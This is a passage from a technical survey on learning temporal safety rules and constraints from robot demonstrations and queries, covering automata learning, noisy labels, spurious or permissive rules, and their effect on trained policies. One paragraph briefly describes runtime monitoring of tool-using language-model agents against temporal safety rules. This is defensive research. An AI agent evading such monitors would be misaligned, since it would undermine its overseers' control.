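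They prove that the learned machine never accepts a trace that breaks the written rule. If no demonstration breaks the rule, then every move in the prefix tree has a matching move in the safety automaton. The algorithm merges only states that are matched to the same automaton state, which preserves these matches, so any trace the final machine accepts must satisfy the rule. This holds for any number of demonstrations and however many states the algorithm merges.

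One case study used the robot's task and five demonstrations from 2017. With a cautious setting of the parameter that controls merging, an ordinary algorithm learned a reasonable automaton in less than 0.01 seconds. With an aggressive setting, it learned only "reach a charger" and omitted the lava and water rules. Watanabe and colleagues describe choosing this parameter as an open problem. When they added the safety rule to the merging, the aggressive setting produced a small automaton with the right goal and both rules.

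An equally safe alternative is to learn first and then intersect the result with the safety automaton. In this test, that gave a machine with 13 states and 36 transitions. It also distorted the transition probabilities that record the demonstrator's preferences, because removing the unsafe transitions meant rescaling the others. The average error was about 22 times as large as with the rule built into the merging.

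The guarantee covers only the rules that someone wrote down. If a person writes "never lava" but forgets the drying rule, the safety automaton has only one state that the robot can leave. Every state of the prefix tree is then paired with that state, so the check blocks no merges. The case study's formula also differs from the rule in the running example because it uses only "always" and "next". It therefore bans charging for a fixed number of steps, and a robot that waits ten steps on plain floor counts as dry. If the real robot takes longer to dry, the proof covers the wrong rule, and the formula allows the robot to charge while it is still wet.

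A prior rule doesn't prevent restrictive errors either, since it only removes traces. In the cautious run, the learned automaton required the robot to step onto a charger immediately after a mat, as it had in every demonstration that crossed a mat.

Written rules are also a starting point for monitoring language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. *VIGIL* (2026) turns written specifications of an agent's skills into temporal safety rules such as "this action is permitted only after that check", much like the drying rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded runs from two security benchmarks against temporal rules that people specified. It concludes that history-dependent rules can't be enforced unless the recordings include where each piece of data came from. The robot whose sensors can't tell a mat from plain floor has the same kind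 of problem.

### Asking about particular traces

A learner that can ask questions needn't wait for the expert to produce an informative run, such as one that crosses a mat while dry. Angluin proved in 1987 that a learner can recover any DFA exactly if a teacher answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the rule allows a particular trace. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher replies with a trace that the automaton misclassifies.

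Angluin's algorithm, L*, keeps a table of answers. Each row is a trace, and each column is a possible continuation. Two traces lead to the same state if their rows agree. On the robot's rule, with plain floor left out, it proceeds as follows:

1. The learner asks about the empty trace and about w, d, c and l. The teacher forbids only l.
2. The learner asks about the continuations of l, all of which the teacher forbids. There are now two different rows, so the learner proposes a two-state automaton for "never lava".
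3. The teacher rejects it and gives the counterexample "w c".
4. The empty trace and "w" have had identical rows, but adding c to them gives different answers. The learner therefore adds c as a column and fills in the table.
5. There are now three different rows. The learner proposes the three-state safety automaton, and the teacher accepts it.

| Trace so far | Allowed? | Still allowed if c follows? | State |
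|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes | Dry |
| w | yes | no | Wet |
| l | no | no | Violated |

This takes 30 membership queries. Seventeen of them are about extensions of a trace that the teacher has already forbidden, so a learner designed to learn safety rules can skip these and needs only 13. The teacher can answer all 30 without any robot touching lava.

The equivalence query is the weak point, because a person who could check a proposed automaton against the rule could usually have written the rule down. The standard substitute is to draw random traces and compare the automaton's verdicts with the teacher's. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, give the number of traces needed in the k-th check so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final automaton misjudges at most a fraction ε of random traces:

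$$m_k \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + k \ln 2\Big).$$

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check needs 369 traces and the second needs 439. The 1% error bound applies to traces drawn in the same way as the test traces, and a trained robot's runs will not look like random ones.

Hsiung and colleagues also replace the membership query with a comparison, where the teacher says which of two traces is better or that they are equal. They argue that people are better at comparing than at assigning numbers. Their algorithm, REMAP, fills the table with unknowns. If the teacher rates two traces as equal, REMAP merges their unknowns; otherwise it records which unknown is larger. Once the table is complete, a constraint solver finds values that fit the recorded comparisons. Each state of the learned machine has an output from an ordered list, which could be "allowed" and "forbidden"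 or a finer scale such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal.

Comparisons don't show where on the scale a trace belongs, so the teacher must supply the correct value with each counterexample. REMAP then recovers the smallest correct machine with at most n + v − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of states and v the number of possible outputs. For the robot's rule, that is four queries. In tests on 14 tasks, the number of comparisons grew as about 0.21 N ln N for N distinct traces. With 1,000 traces, that is about 1,460 comparisons, versus 1,000 membership queries. REMAP always found the correct machine with an exact equivalence check, and its success rate with an approximate check rose as the researchers drew more random traces.

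### Language models and partial answers

The teacher in *L*LM* is a language model given a written description of the task. When asked to write the whole DFA, the model produced one with a seemingly random structure, so *L*LM* asks it only membership queries and forces each reply to end in "yes", "no" or "unsure". To choose a query, the learner finds two small DFAs that fit all the marked traces so far, then asks about a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. DISS, the search that guesses marks from demonstrations, supplies the rest of the examples.

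The test used the robot's grid, two demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from 2023. Without questions, the search always ran out of iterations before finding a DFA that scored as well as the true one. Allowing up to 32 questions per iteration improved the scores, and many runs found exactly the true DFA. Even with all the rules in the description, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of reasoning about the demonstrations.

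Letting the model answer "unsure" made a clear difference, because without that option it would often reason that it was unsure and then make up an answer. This problem was worse for L* than for the learner that compares two DFAs. L* cannot use "unsure" answers, which the researchers counted as "no", and it asks many questions whose answers matter little, each giving the model another chance to make one up.

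A learner can instead allow for gaps in the teacher's answers from the start. In *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026), the teacher can reply "don't care", and the algorithm looks for the smallest DFA that accepts every trace the teacher allows and rejects every trace it forbids. The algorithm stores the answers in a tree and treats two states as different once the teacher has answered "yes" to a continuation from one and "no" to the same continuation from the other. A solver then looks for the smallest DFA that fits the tree, and the teacher checks it. The algorithm solved 1,805 of 1,900 standard test problems within 200 seconds each, compared with 1,073 for an earlier method.

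In one example, an online store crashes whenever a customer removes an item after adding it twice. A DFA that accepts exactly the crashing inputs needs 20 states, because it must also track logins and other irrelevant details. If the teacher lets the automaton either accept or reject impossible inputs, the learner finds a compact automaton that describes only the bug.

This framework treats "don't know" the same as "don't care", but the two should have different effects for a safety rule. After either answer, the learner accepts or rejects the trace depending on which keeps the machine smaller. If the teacher answered "don't know" to every trace in which a wet robot charges, the smallest machine would be "never lava", and the learned rule would allow the robot to charge while wet even though the teacher was unsure about it. A cautious designer would count these answers as "no" or pass the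 questions to someone who knows.

### When the teacher is wrong

One mistaken answer can change the rule for many traces. If the teacher in the L* example wrongly forbids "d c", the row for "d" becomes yes, no, the same as the row for "w", so the learned automaton treats a dry robot as wet after it crosses a mat. The automaton still has three states, but it now forbids every run in which a dry robot crosses a mat once and then charges. An exact equivalence check would expose the error, but L* has no step for withdrawing a stored answer.

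A teacher that has forgotten the drying rule does more damage, because its mistakes are consistent. It allows "w c" and accepts "never lava" at the first equivalence query, so the learning ends with no sign of an error. The language model in *L*LM* made a similar mistake in a printed transcript. Given the full rules and the sequence charger, charger, mat, it noted that the sequence contained a charger, as the first rule required, and answered "yes" without checking the other two rules. The answer was right, but the same shortcut would approve charger, water, charger. Today's models are much stronger than Mixtral and would probably make this mistake less often, but no model can reliably recover an arbitrary rule that its description leaves out. In *L*LM* the demonstrations provide a check, since an automaton that makes the expert's behaviour surprising gets a poor score.

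Imperfect equivalence checks cause errors too. Laumen and colleagues also learned descriptions of bugs in control software for chip-making machines, using randomised tests instead of a perfect check. Their method finds the smallest possible automaton when the checks are perfect, but on one problem it returned an automaton with six states while an earlier method returned one with four. They attribute such cases to tests that missed a counterexample, so an automaton that was too small passed.

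REMAP assumes a consistent teacher, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent ones to future work. If a teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no values can satisfy all three preferences. If a teacher carelessly judges an allowed trace and a forbidden one equal, REMAP assigns both the same unknown value, and therefore the same verdict.

### When the recording is wrong

Even if every mark is correct, a faulty sensor can corrupt the trace. Suppose the mat sensor fails and a lawful run is recorded as water, floor, charger. A learner that treats the recording as accurate must reject the true rule.

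*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each recorded trace with a group of traces that could have produced it, namely every trace that differs from the recording in at most k places. A place is one label at one step. With four labels, three steps and k = 1, the group has 13 members, including water, mat, charger. The learner looks for the shortest LTL formula that gives the correct verdict on at least one member of each group, though the formula may fail on a set fraction of the groups.

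They generated traces from known formulas, corrupted them, and compared their method with an existing learner that tolerates wrong marks but trusts the recordings:

| True formula | Existing learner | Fahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always, if the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step | Four different settings gave three formulas, none close | "Whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied" in three of four settings |
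| x₀ is never true | x₀ is always true | x₀ is false at the first step |
| Once x₁ is true, x₀ stays true for good | x₁ is false at the first step | Whenever x₁ is true, x₀ is true |
| x₀ is true eventually | x₀ is true at the first step | x₀ is true at the first step |

None of the learned formulas matched the true one in these tests or the three others. Fahim and colleagues judge that theirs come closer, but they compare the formulas by eye and leave a numerical measure to future work. Both learners got the second row badly wrong, although it is the simplest possible safety rule. The new method's formula lets x₀ happen at any time after the first step.

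This may be partly because tolerating noise weakens the evidence from violations. Suppose x₀ happens at step 3 and someone correctly marks the run as a violation. Changing one label gives a trace in which x₀ also happens at the first step, so with k = 1 the shorter formula "x₀ is false at the first step" explains the violation just as well as "never x₀". Likewise, the robot's trace "w c", marked as a violation, is one change away from a trace in which the robot also touches lava, so it no longer rules out the formula "never lava". Fahim and colleagues let the user require that certain labels appear in the formula. This would keep the learner from ignoring water and chargers altogether, but it can't restore a missing "always".

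## How do learned rules come out spurious, too strict or too permissive?

Accurate recordings of a competent expert can still lead to a wrong rule. The automaton may have too little memory, the labels may not match the hazard, or the learner may use an incorrect model of the expert's goals or physical abilities.

### Too few states

If the learner merges Dry and Wet, the automaton has only one state that the robot can leave, so it can only ban a label entirely or always allow it. The transition for c either leads to Violated, which forbids charging altogether, or returns to the merged state, which allows charging while wet. If every recording stops before the robot reaches a charger, the strictest rule that fits forbids charging. If the data include even one lawful charge, that rule no longer fits, and the learned rule must also allow charging while wet.

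More demonstrations do not help. Suppose the learner always returns the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations. From the demonstration "c" alone, it bans lava, water and mats. After "w d c" is added, every label except l (lava) has appeared in a lawful run, and only "never lava" fits. The learned rule has gone from too strict to too permissive, even though the new demonstration was correct.

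A learner allowed a third state may not use it. On the earlier grid where the water lay off the direct path, the learner needed 63 demonstrations to justify the water clause, so with 40 it returns "never lava".

The memoryless constraint learners that Cho and colleagues used as baselines had this problem because of their design. Two of them earned high rewards on the wiping and peg tasks, but only because their policies behaved as if there were no constraint.

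### Habits that look like rules

Suppose two equally long corridors lead to the charger, and the right-hand one has a carpet that the trace records as a label. The expert always turns left out of habit. A maximum-entropy expert with no rule against carpet would turn left half the time, so each demonstration gives one bit of evidence for "never carpet". In the simple code used earlier, all two-state automata over the same labels have the same length, so adding this ban to "never lava" does not lengthen the description. After ten demonstrations, the spurious rule is 1,024 times as likely as the true one. If the learner also considered habits, a habit and a ban would predict the same runs.

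*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes the same problem for robots with a known reference controller, which steers to the goal but ignores safety. The learner compares the expert with a version of this controller that changes its actions only where the learned constraint requires it. If the expert departs from the controller for a reason other than safety, the learner adds the places the expert skipped to the forbidden region.

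In their simplest test, a robot had to get past a round obstacle, and all 150 demonstrations passed close to it. The learner found the obstacle but also marked the area farther out as forbidden, because no expert had gone there. With a safety filter trained on the learned labels, the robot reached its goal in 80.6% of runs, compared with 86.2% for a filter trained on true labels. It never collided with either filter. An earlier method, ROCBF, treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. It also avoided all collisions, but the robot reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs.

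In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) consider it reasonable to infer that places no expert visited must be unsafe. This inference holds in their simulated tasks because they set the limits by experiment so that an agent without the constraint would tend to break them. In other settings, it would also label as unsafe any place that experts had no reason to visit.

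The demonstrator's equipment can have the same effect as a habit. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers people who control a robot through a restrictive interface, such as a joystick that has to switch between modes. They do as well as the interface allows, but they may be unable to demonstrate the robot's best behaviour. If the joystick moves an arm along one axis at a time, no recording contains a diagonal movement, and a learner could conclude that diagonal movements are forbidden. Collecting more recordings through the same interface averages out random mistakes but does not add the missing movements.

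### Markers that accompany the hazard

Suppose yellow tape surrounds every pool of lava. The robot cannot reach lava without crossing tape, so an expert following no rule would cross tape at least as often as it touched lava. If it would cross tape in 15% of runs and touch lava in 10%, ten demonstrations that do neither give 2.3 bits of evidence for "never tape" and only 1.5 bits for "never lava", so the likelihood favours the tape rule even though lava is the hazard.

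Greedy constraint inference would therefore ban tape first. Lava is then out of reach, so banning it removes no further probability, and the algorithm never adds that ban. Scobee and Sastry's method left parts of an obstacle unbanned for the same reason. The learned rule allows the robot to drive into lava in a building without tape, and causes a pointless detour in one with tape around a flower bed. A demonstration in which the expert crosses tape without touching lava would refute the rule, but an expert does that only if it makes the route shorter.

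Correlated quantities cause the same problem even without labels. In one task used by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated ant earns reward for forward speed under a hidden limit on how fast its joints turn. Forward speed and joint speed are correlated, so most runs that beat the expert by breaking the limit also move forward faster. The constraint network takes both speeds as input, and the demonstrations may not show which one the expert was limiting.

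### Missing labels

If a learner's sensors record a drying mat as plain floor, it cannot express the water rule, but it still returns a rule. Suppose that in every demonstration the robot took at least three steps on what looked like floor between water and charger, one of them actually on a mat. The rule "take at least three floor steps between water and charger" then fits the data. It is too permissive because it lets a wet robot wait on ordinary floor and then charge, and too strict because it forbids a robot to charge one step after drying itself. Demonstrations with mats closer to the charger lower the required number of steps until the rule only forbids stepping straight from water onto a charger.

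Experiments rarely test the choice of vocabulary, because researchers usually supply the right one. Cho and colleagues gave every method the features that the true rule depends on. In the peg task, these included the distances from the peg's edge to the hole and to the gripper's jaw. Their results therefore measure how well each method finds a formula when it already has the right features.

Liu and colleagues point out that drivers keep farther from trucks than from cars and slow down on crowded roads. A learner that cannot distinguish trucks from cars has to learn one distance for both, which will be too long behind cars, too short behind trucks, or both.

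### The wrong reward

When an expert passes up a better route, the learner infers that a rule forbids it. This inference is sound only if the learner knows what "better" means to the expert. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) states the usual assumptions: the reward is known and contains no penalty for breaking the hidden constraint, and every demonstration obeys the constraint and is at most a fixed amount worse than the best run that obeys it.

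Suppose the charger beside the mat works at half speed, but the learner assumes that all chargers are equal. The expert dries itself and walks past the slow charger to a fast one. The learner sees the expert give up several steps of charging and can explain this with the rule "no charger on the step after a mat". This rule accepts every demonstration, but it is spurious because the expert was only avoiding the slow charger.

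Zhang and colleagues tested how errors in the reward affect CF-KKT, their method that labels higher-reward variations of the demonstrations as violations. They replaced the true reward with a neural network's estimate and trained policies under the resulting constraints. One network learned only to predict the reward's value. Another also learned to match the reward's slopes, meaning how it changes with small changes in state and action. The table gives the average number of steps in violation out of 1,000, over ten random seeds.

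| Simulated robot and hidden limit | True reward | Estimate of values only | Estimate of values and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speed | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With the values-only estimate, violations rose on all five tasks, though results often varied widely between seeds. On three tasks the policies also earned more reward than under the true reward's constraint, as expected from a rule that is too permissive. On the ant with the joint limit and on the hopper they earned less, so the learned constraint probably blocked harmless behaviour while missing harmful behaviour.

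A network can predict values well but get the slopes wrong, which matters because the KKT conditions compare the slopes of the reward and the constraint. However, Zhang and colleagues trained the better estimate using the true reward's slopes, which a learner that does not know the reward would not have.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) avoids mistaking a preference for a ban in the way described above, because it does not use the reward. It assumes that several experts have different goals but share the same constraints, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. If every expert's expected cost is within the budget, so is that of any policy whose average feature values are a mixture of the experts', whatever the weights are. The method allows only these policies, so it tends to be too strict when there are few experts.

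### Careless experts

An expert who is merely inefficient makes the learned rules too strict. In a simpler experiment, Zhang and colleagues specified the hidden constraint as a limit on how far back the robot could go, and the learner estimated that limit from one demonstration. The true limit was −3. The learner's estimate was −2.98 for the half-cheetah but −2.05 for the ant, which forbids almost a full unit of safe ground. The ant's demonstration fitted the conditions for an optimal run less well. ICSDICE, the comparison method, also used runs from worse policies, and its estimates were too strict for the half-cheetah (−1.23) and too permissive for the ant (−3.99).

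An expert who breaks the rule by accident can erase it. Under a strict model, one breach gives the true rule a probability of zero. A more tolerant learner could assume that the expert ignores the rule in a small fraction ε of runs. If an expert with no rule would break it with probability p, then adding the rule multiplies the likelihood of a run by

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}+\varepsilon \;\text{ if the run keeps the rule, and by }\; \varepsilon \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

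With ε = 0.05, one breach counts 4.3 bits against a rule. Three lawful demonstrations offset it on the earlier grid where the forbidden shortcut was tempting (p = 0.67), but it takes about 26 on the grid where the water lay off the path (p = 0.11). A false rule can survive in the same way. If a lawful demonstration contradicts a spurious ban that would have removed 67% of the probability, three demonstrations that happen to fit the ban are enough to outweigh the contradiction.

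Liu and colleagues made simulated experts sometimes act at random, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the true constraint. As that share grew, policies trained under the learned constraints broke the true constraint more often and earned less reward. The maximum-entropy method of Anwar's team held up best, although it also got much worse at 80%. Its robustness is less impressive because its policies broke the constraint in 40% of half-cheetah test runs even with clean demonstrations. In a similar test by Baert's team, accuracy had already halved at 30%.

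Users who know which demonstrations are bad can give the learner that information. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) presents a method that lets users sort demonstrations into groups ranked by how badly they break the constraints. The method infers the constraints from this ranking without computing a new policy for every candidate set of constraints.

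When the data leave the rule uncertain, a designer can choose whether to err toward a rule that is too strict or too permissive. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the user set the required confidence that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. Levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance between violations and reward. At 80%, violations eventually fell below 20%, and adding expert runs raised the reward.

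### When failure is already inevitable

Even with an optimal expert, a known reward and unlimited demonstrations, the learned rule can reflect the expert's physical dynamics as well as the hazard. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes states that violate a constraint from states that still satisfy it but from which the robot's dynamics make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a tree may already be too close to stop.

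For this reason, constraint learning recovers the whole backward reachable tube, where the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding failure, and not just the failures inside it. After showing that an expert who avoids one also avoids the other, Qadri and colleagues prove this by following one round of the game between constraints and policies:

1. With no constraint, a maximum-entropy policy visits every state with some probability, ρ₀(s).
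2. The expert also maximises entropy, so it visits every state outside the tube with some probability ρ_E(s), and never visits a state inside it.
3. The constraint player trains a classifier to separate the two sets of visited states. The best possible classifier outputs log(ρ₀(s)/ρ_E(s)).
4. This is infinite wherever the expert never goes and finite everywhere else, so the states marked as forbidden are exactly the tube.

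Step 2 is the most demanding because the classifier also marks safe states as forbidden if no expert visits them, as it did in Yang and Sibai's test. Qadri and colleagues suggest that demonstrations of many tasks can cover these states.

The speeds in their car experiment explain why the learned region was larger for the sluggish car than for the agile one. Both cars drift forward at 0.6, and disturbances push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5, so when facing the obstacle it could reverse at 0.9, fast enough to resist any push. The sluggish car could change its speed by only 0.7 and so reverse at only 0.1, which meant that a strong push close to the obstacle would carry it in. Yang and Sibai's results are consistent with this. Their robot in the obstacle test could stop instantly, so its tube was the obstacle itself. For a pendulum, the learner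 also marked most of the states that lead to failure.

### The same rule for better and worse brakes

Suppose the expert drives towards lava at 8 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres, so the learned rule forbids being closer than 8 metres to the lava at that speed.

A robot that brakes twice as hard can stop in 4 metres, so the rule is too strict for it and forbids 4 metres of safe approach. A robot that brakes half as hard needs 16 metres. At 12 metres it can no longer avoid the lava, but it doesn't violate the rule until it is 8 metres away, so the rule is too permissive to serve as a warning. The rule still works as a constraint on whole runs, since a policy that must never enter the forbidden region and accounts for its own braking distance will start braking at 16 metres.

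Qadri and colleagues argue that the worse robot also becomes overcautious, but this does not follow from their assumption that its tube contains the expert's. From any state outside its own tube, the robot can stay outside that tube indefinitely, and therefore outside the expert's smaller one, so avoiding the expert's tube rules out none of the states from which it can stay safe. It would lose some of those states only if neither tube contained the other, for instance if it braked worse but turned better than the expert.

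In the product process, failure means entering Violated, and the tube consists of pairs of a cell and an automaton state. A wet robot directly above a charger is in the tube because the wind may push it down onto the charger, while a dry robot on the same cell is not. The tube extends up the column but stops at a mat, because a wet robot that the wind pushes down from above the mat dries on the way. An expert with a budget of zero avoids all these pairs, so a learner that works on cells and automaton states would add "a wet robot may not be above a charger" to the rule.

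On a grid without wind, this addition is too strict. With sideways wind, it still forbids harmless cells and does not cover the cells beside the charger, where a gust now leads to a breach. A learner restricted to the four labels avoids this mistake, as it did with the cells above lava.

### Testing a learned rule

Counting violations alone favours rules that are too strict, so the test must also include reward. Liu and colleagues found that some random noise in the environment lowered the violation rates of two methods because it made their learned constraints stricter. If the expert is close to optimal, no policy that obeys the true rule can earn much more than the expert, so a policy that does probably benefits from a learned rule that is too permissive. This check works without knowing the true rule. A policy that earns far less than the expert points to a rule that is too strict or to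 poor training.

Both signs appear in results that Papadopoulos and Vouros report for VICRL, the method Liu and colleagues proposed. It learned each task from 40 human demonstrations, none of which incurred any cost:

| Task | Human's reward | VICRL's reward | VICRL's cost | Cost without a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering to goals among hazards | 11.4 | 21.9 | 63.0 | 57.2 |
| Driving a car to press buttons | 14.1 | −14.1 | 34.7 | 431.8 |

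On the first task, VICRL earned almost twice the human's reward and was no safer than unconstrained training. On the second, it cut the cost by 92% but failed the task.

Simulations allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can repeat the training with the true rule. Yang and Sibai's simulated quadrotor crashed in 17.1% of runs with a filter trained on learned labels and in 1.5% with one trained on true labels, so most of the crashes came from errors in the labels. In one of Zhang and colleagues' mazes, the robot spent 9.3% of its steps in violation with the learned map and 6.0% with the true one. It broke the rule even with the true map because it cut corners while following its planned route. To score the maps themselves, Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of positions with the highest predicted danger as forbidden for every method, so the score measures where a rule falls but not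 whether it forbids too much.

For two candidate automata, a short search finds the simplest case on which they disagree:

1. Start both automata and record their states as a pair.
2. For each label, work out which pair comes next, and keep the pairs that have not come up before.
3. Continue until one automaton is in Violated and the other is not. The labels along the way spell out the shortest trace on which the rules disagree.
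4. Ask a person who knows the rule whether that trace is allowed, and drop the candidate that got it wrong.

Two three-state automata have nine pairs of states, so the trace has at most eight steps. In Cho and colleagues' region-avoiding task, the search would find the trace "green, red", which exposes the gap in the learned formula.

The search needs a rival rule to compare with, and each cause of error suggests one. It also suggests a held-out grid that separates two things that always went together in the demonstrations:

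| Suspected error | Learned rule | Trace to ask about | Grid that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few states | Never lava | w, c | Charger next to water, mat far away |
| Habit | Never carpet | Carpet | Left corridor blocked |
| Marker | Never tape | l, with no tape before it | Lava without tape |
| Missing label | Three floor steps between water and charger | w, three floor steps, c | No mats |
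| Wrong reward | No charger straight after a mat | d, c | One charger, reachable only across a mat |
| Expert's dynamics | No wet robot above a charger | Wet robot passes above a charger, then dries | No wind |

New demonstrations on familiar grids are a weaker test. If a learned rule rejected 5% of the expert's lawful runs, 59 new runs would all pass less than 5% of the time, so 59 passes are good evidence that the rule rejects less than 5% of that expert's lawful runs. This test does not detect permissive errors. Qiu and colleagues instead choose which demonstrations to request, and this reduces both kinds of error in the obstacles they learn.

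Reviewers should judge traces rather than formulas, since formulas that look alike can differ in meaning. An answer of "it depends" is also useful because it can show that a label is missing. For example, whether a robot may charge after crossing water and taking three floor steps depends on whether one of those steps was on a mat. The reviewer should not be the person who gave the demonstrations, because someone who always turns left may also believe that turning right is forbidden.

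## How do errors in a learned rule reach the policy, and what limits the damage?

Some errors will get past those tests, and an engineer will then train a policy under a wrong rule. Write φ* for the true rule and φ̂ for the learned one. A run that breaks the true rule may or may not break the learned rule too. If it does not, its trace is a permissive error, and the set of all such traces is the permissive gap. The runs that break both rules are only some of the runs that break the learned rule, so for any policy π

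$$\Pr_\pi(\text{run breaks } \varphi^*) \;\le\; \Pr_\pi(\text{run breaks } \hat\varphi) \;+\; \Pr_\pi(\text{trace lies in the permissive gap}).$$

Training limits only the first term. The budget b caps the probability of breaking the learned rule, but runs in the gap don't count against b.

The learned rule and the true rule determine which traces are in the gap, but the policy and the workspace determine how often a run ends up there. An expert who obeys the true rule never produces such a trace, so the gap's estimated probability would stay at zero even after a thousand more expert runs. The relevant probability is the one under the new policy, on the grid where the robot will work.

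### How reward fills the gap

Suppose that on the grid where the expert gave demonstrations, all the water was far from the chargers. The expert never had a reason to charge while wet, so the learner outputs "never lava" and omits the rule about drying off before charging. The robot then moves to a new grid, where its route runs for eleven steps along the upper edge of a pool, and wind blows it into the water on about 30% of runs. From the water, the direct route to the charger gives a reward of 10, and the route through a mat gives 8. A robot that stays dry gets 10.

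| Policy on the new grid | Average reward | Runs that break the learned rule | Runs that break the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy under the true rule | 9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Best policy under the learned rule | 10 | 0% | 30% |

A monitor that runs the learned automaton counts no violations, and lowering the budget to zero changes nothing.

Better training makes this worse. A robot that chose between the two routes at random would break the true rule in half of its wet runs. A maximum-entropy agent takes the direct route 88% of the time with β = 1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 3. If the reward for the direct route were only 7, the same wrong rule would do almost no harm under a well-trained policy. Learning from an expert's choices tends to leave errors of this kind because it misses bans that did not lower the expert's reward. Those bans start to matter when a new grid makes the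 forbidden act worthwhile.

The only sign of the error in the policy's reward is an excess of 0.6 over the 9.4 that an expert would average on the new grid, and only someone with expert runs from that grid can see it. Reviewing the new policy's runs works much better. If a person who knows the drying rule watches ten simulated runs, the chance that none of them shows a breach is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Cho and colleagues test their learned formulas in a similar way. They train a fresh policy in each of ten new environments for one task and in each of four for every other task, so each test uses a policy that could have gained reward by exploiting a gap in the formula.

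### One wrong edge

In the method of Manganaris and colleagues, an error in the automaton can change what a robot may do. For each automaton state, they collect the edges that lead to a failure state, from which no accepting state is reachable. The robot must avoid the labels on those edges while the automaton is in that state. A trained network estimates how safe each action is over the rest of the run, and the policy takes the most rewarding action whose estimated safety is above a threshold.

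In the correct automaton, the robot must always avoid lava and must also avoid chargers when wet. When the robot is on a floor cell beside a charger, the method therefore blocks the step onto the charger only if the robot is wet. Each row below changes one edge of that automaton.

| Wrong edge | Correct target | Labels blocked in Wet | What the trained robot does after getting wet |
|---|---|---|---|
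| From Wet, a charger leads to Dry | Violated | l | Charges at once |
| From Dry, water leads to Dry | Wet | c and l, but no run reaches Wet | Charges at once |
| From Wet, plain floor leads to Dry | Wet | c and l | Takes one step on floor, then charges |
| From Wet, a mat leads to Wet | Dry | c and l | Never charges again |

The first error also prevents the policy from behaving differently when wet. In this method, the network that estimates reward has a separate output for each distinct set of blocked labels, not for each automaton state. With the wrong edge, Dry and Wet both block only lava, so the policy uses the same output for both.

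The other errors don't change the blocked labels but put the automaton in the wrong state, which carries over to later steps. A wrong cost on a single cell, by contrast, matters only when the robot visits that cell. If water fails to move the automaton to Wet, the automaton treats the robot as dry until the robot crosses a mat. If a mat fails to move the automaton back to Dry, it treats the robot as wet for the rest of the run.

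If the learned automaton has the same states as the true one and differs only in some edges, the two stay in the same state until the run first uses one of those edges. The probability of the gap is therefore at most the probability that a run uses a wrong edge. In the first row, both probabilities are 30%. In the last row, the robot may use the wrong edge, but the error is restrictive, so the gap is empty.

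### Rules that forbid too much

Restrictive errors mostly reduce reward. Suppose the learned automaton has the last error in the table, and the new grid has a longer dry route that earns a reward of 9. Under the true rule, walking beside the pool is better because it averages 9.4. Under the learned rule, a robot that falls in can never charge, so that route averages 7 and the robot takes the dry one. The error lowers the average reward by 0.4 per run. Without a dry route, it would lower it by 2.4. If the only way to the charger crossed water, no policy could reach the charger and obey the learned rule.

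A learned rule can also be impossible to obey. If the learner wrongly bans plain floor and the robot starts in the middle of a room, its first step is a violation whatever it does. A method that raises a multiplier while the cost exceeds its limit will keep raising it until the reward no longer matters. When no action passes the safety test, Manganaris and colleagues have the policy take the action with the highest safety estimate. That is sensible when the rule is correct, but here the policy would be choosing actions by how badly they break an incorrect rule.

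A false violation can lead to real ones because, in the product process described at the start, a run incurs a cost of 1 on entering Violated and nothing afterwards. Suppose the learned rule wrongly forbids a dry robot to cross a mat, and the wind pushes it onto one. The automaton enters Violated, and from then on the robot can charge while wet or cross lava at no further cost. The budget still limits how often this happens, because these runs count in the first term of the bound. But an engineer should not dismiss a measured violation as a false alarm without looking at the rest of the run. Manganaris and colleagues require the agent to keep avoiding the labels that lead into the failure state, even after a failure. For the robot, this would mean avoiding lava and chargers for the rest of the run, so it could not charge again after a false violation.

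Some learned rules are too strict because they reflect the expert's physical limits, such as a car's poor brakes. Qadri and colleagues suggest that constraints might transfer better if learners expressed them in features that do not depend on a system's dynamics, provided the new system can match the expert's behaviour on those features. Labels such as "on lava" are features of this kind.

### Errors that come from training

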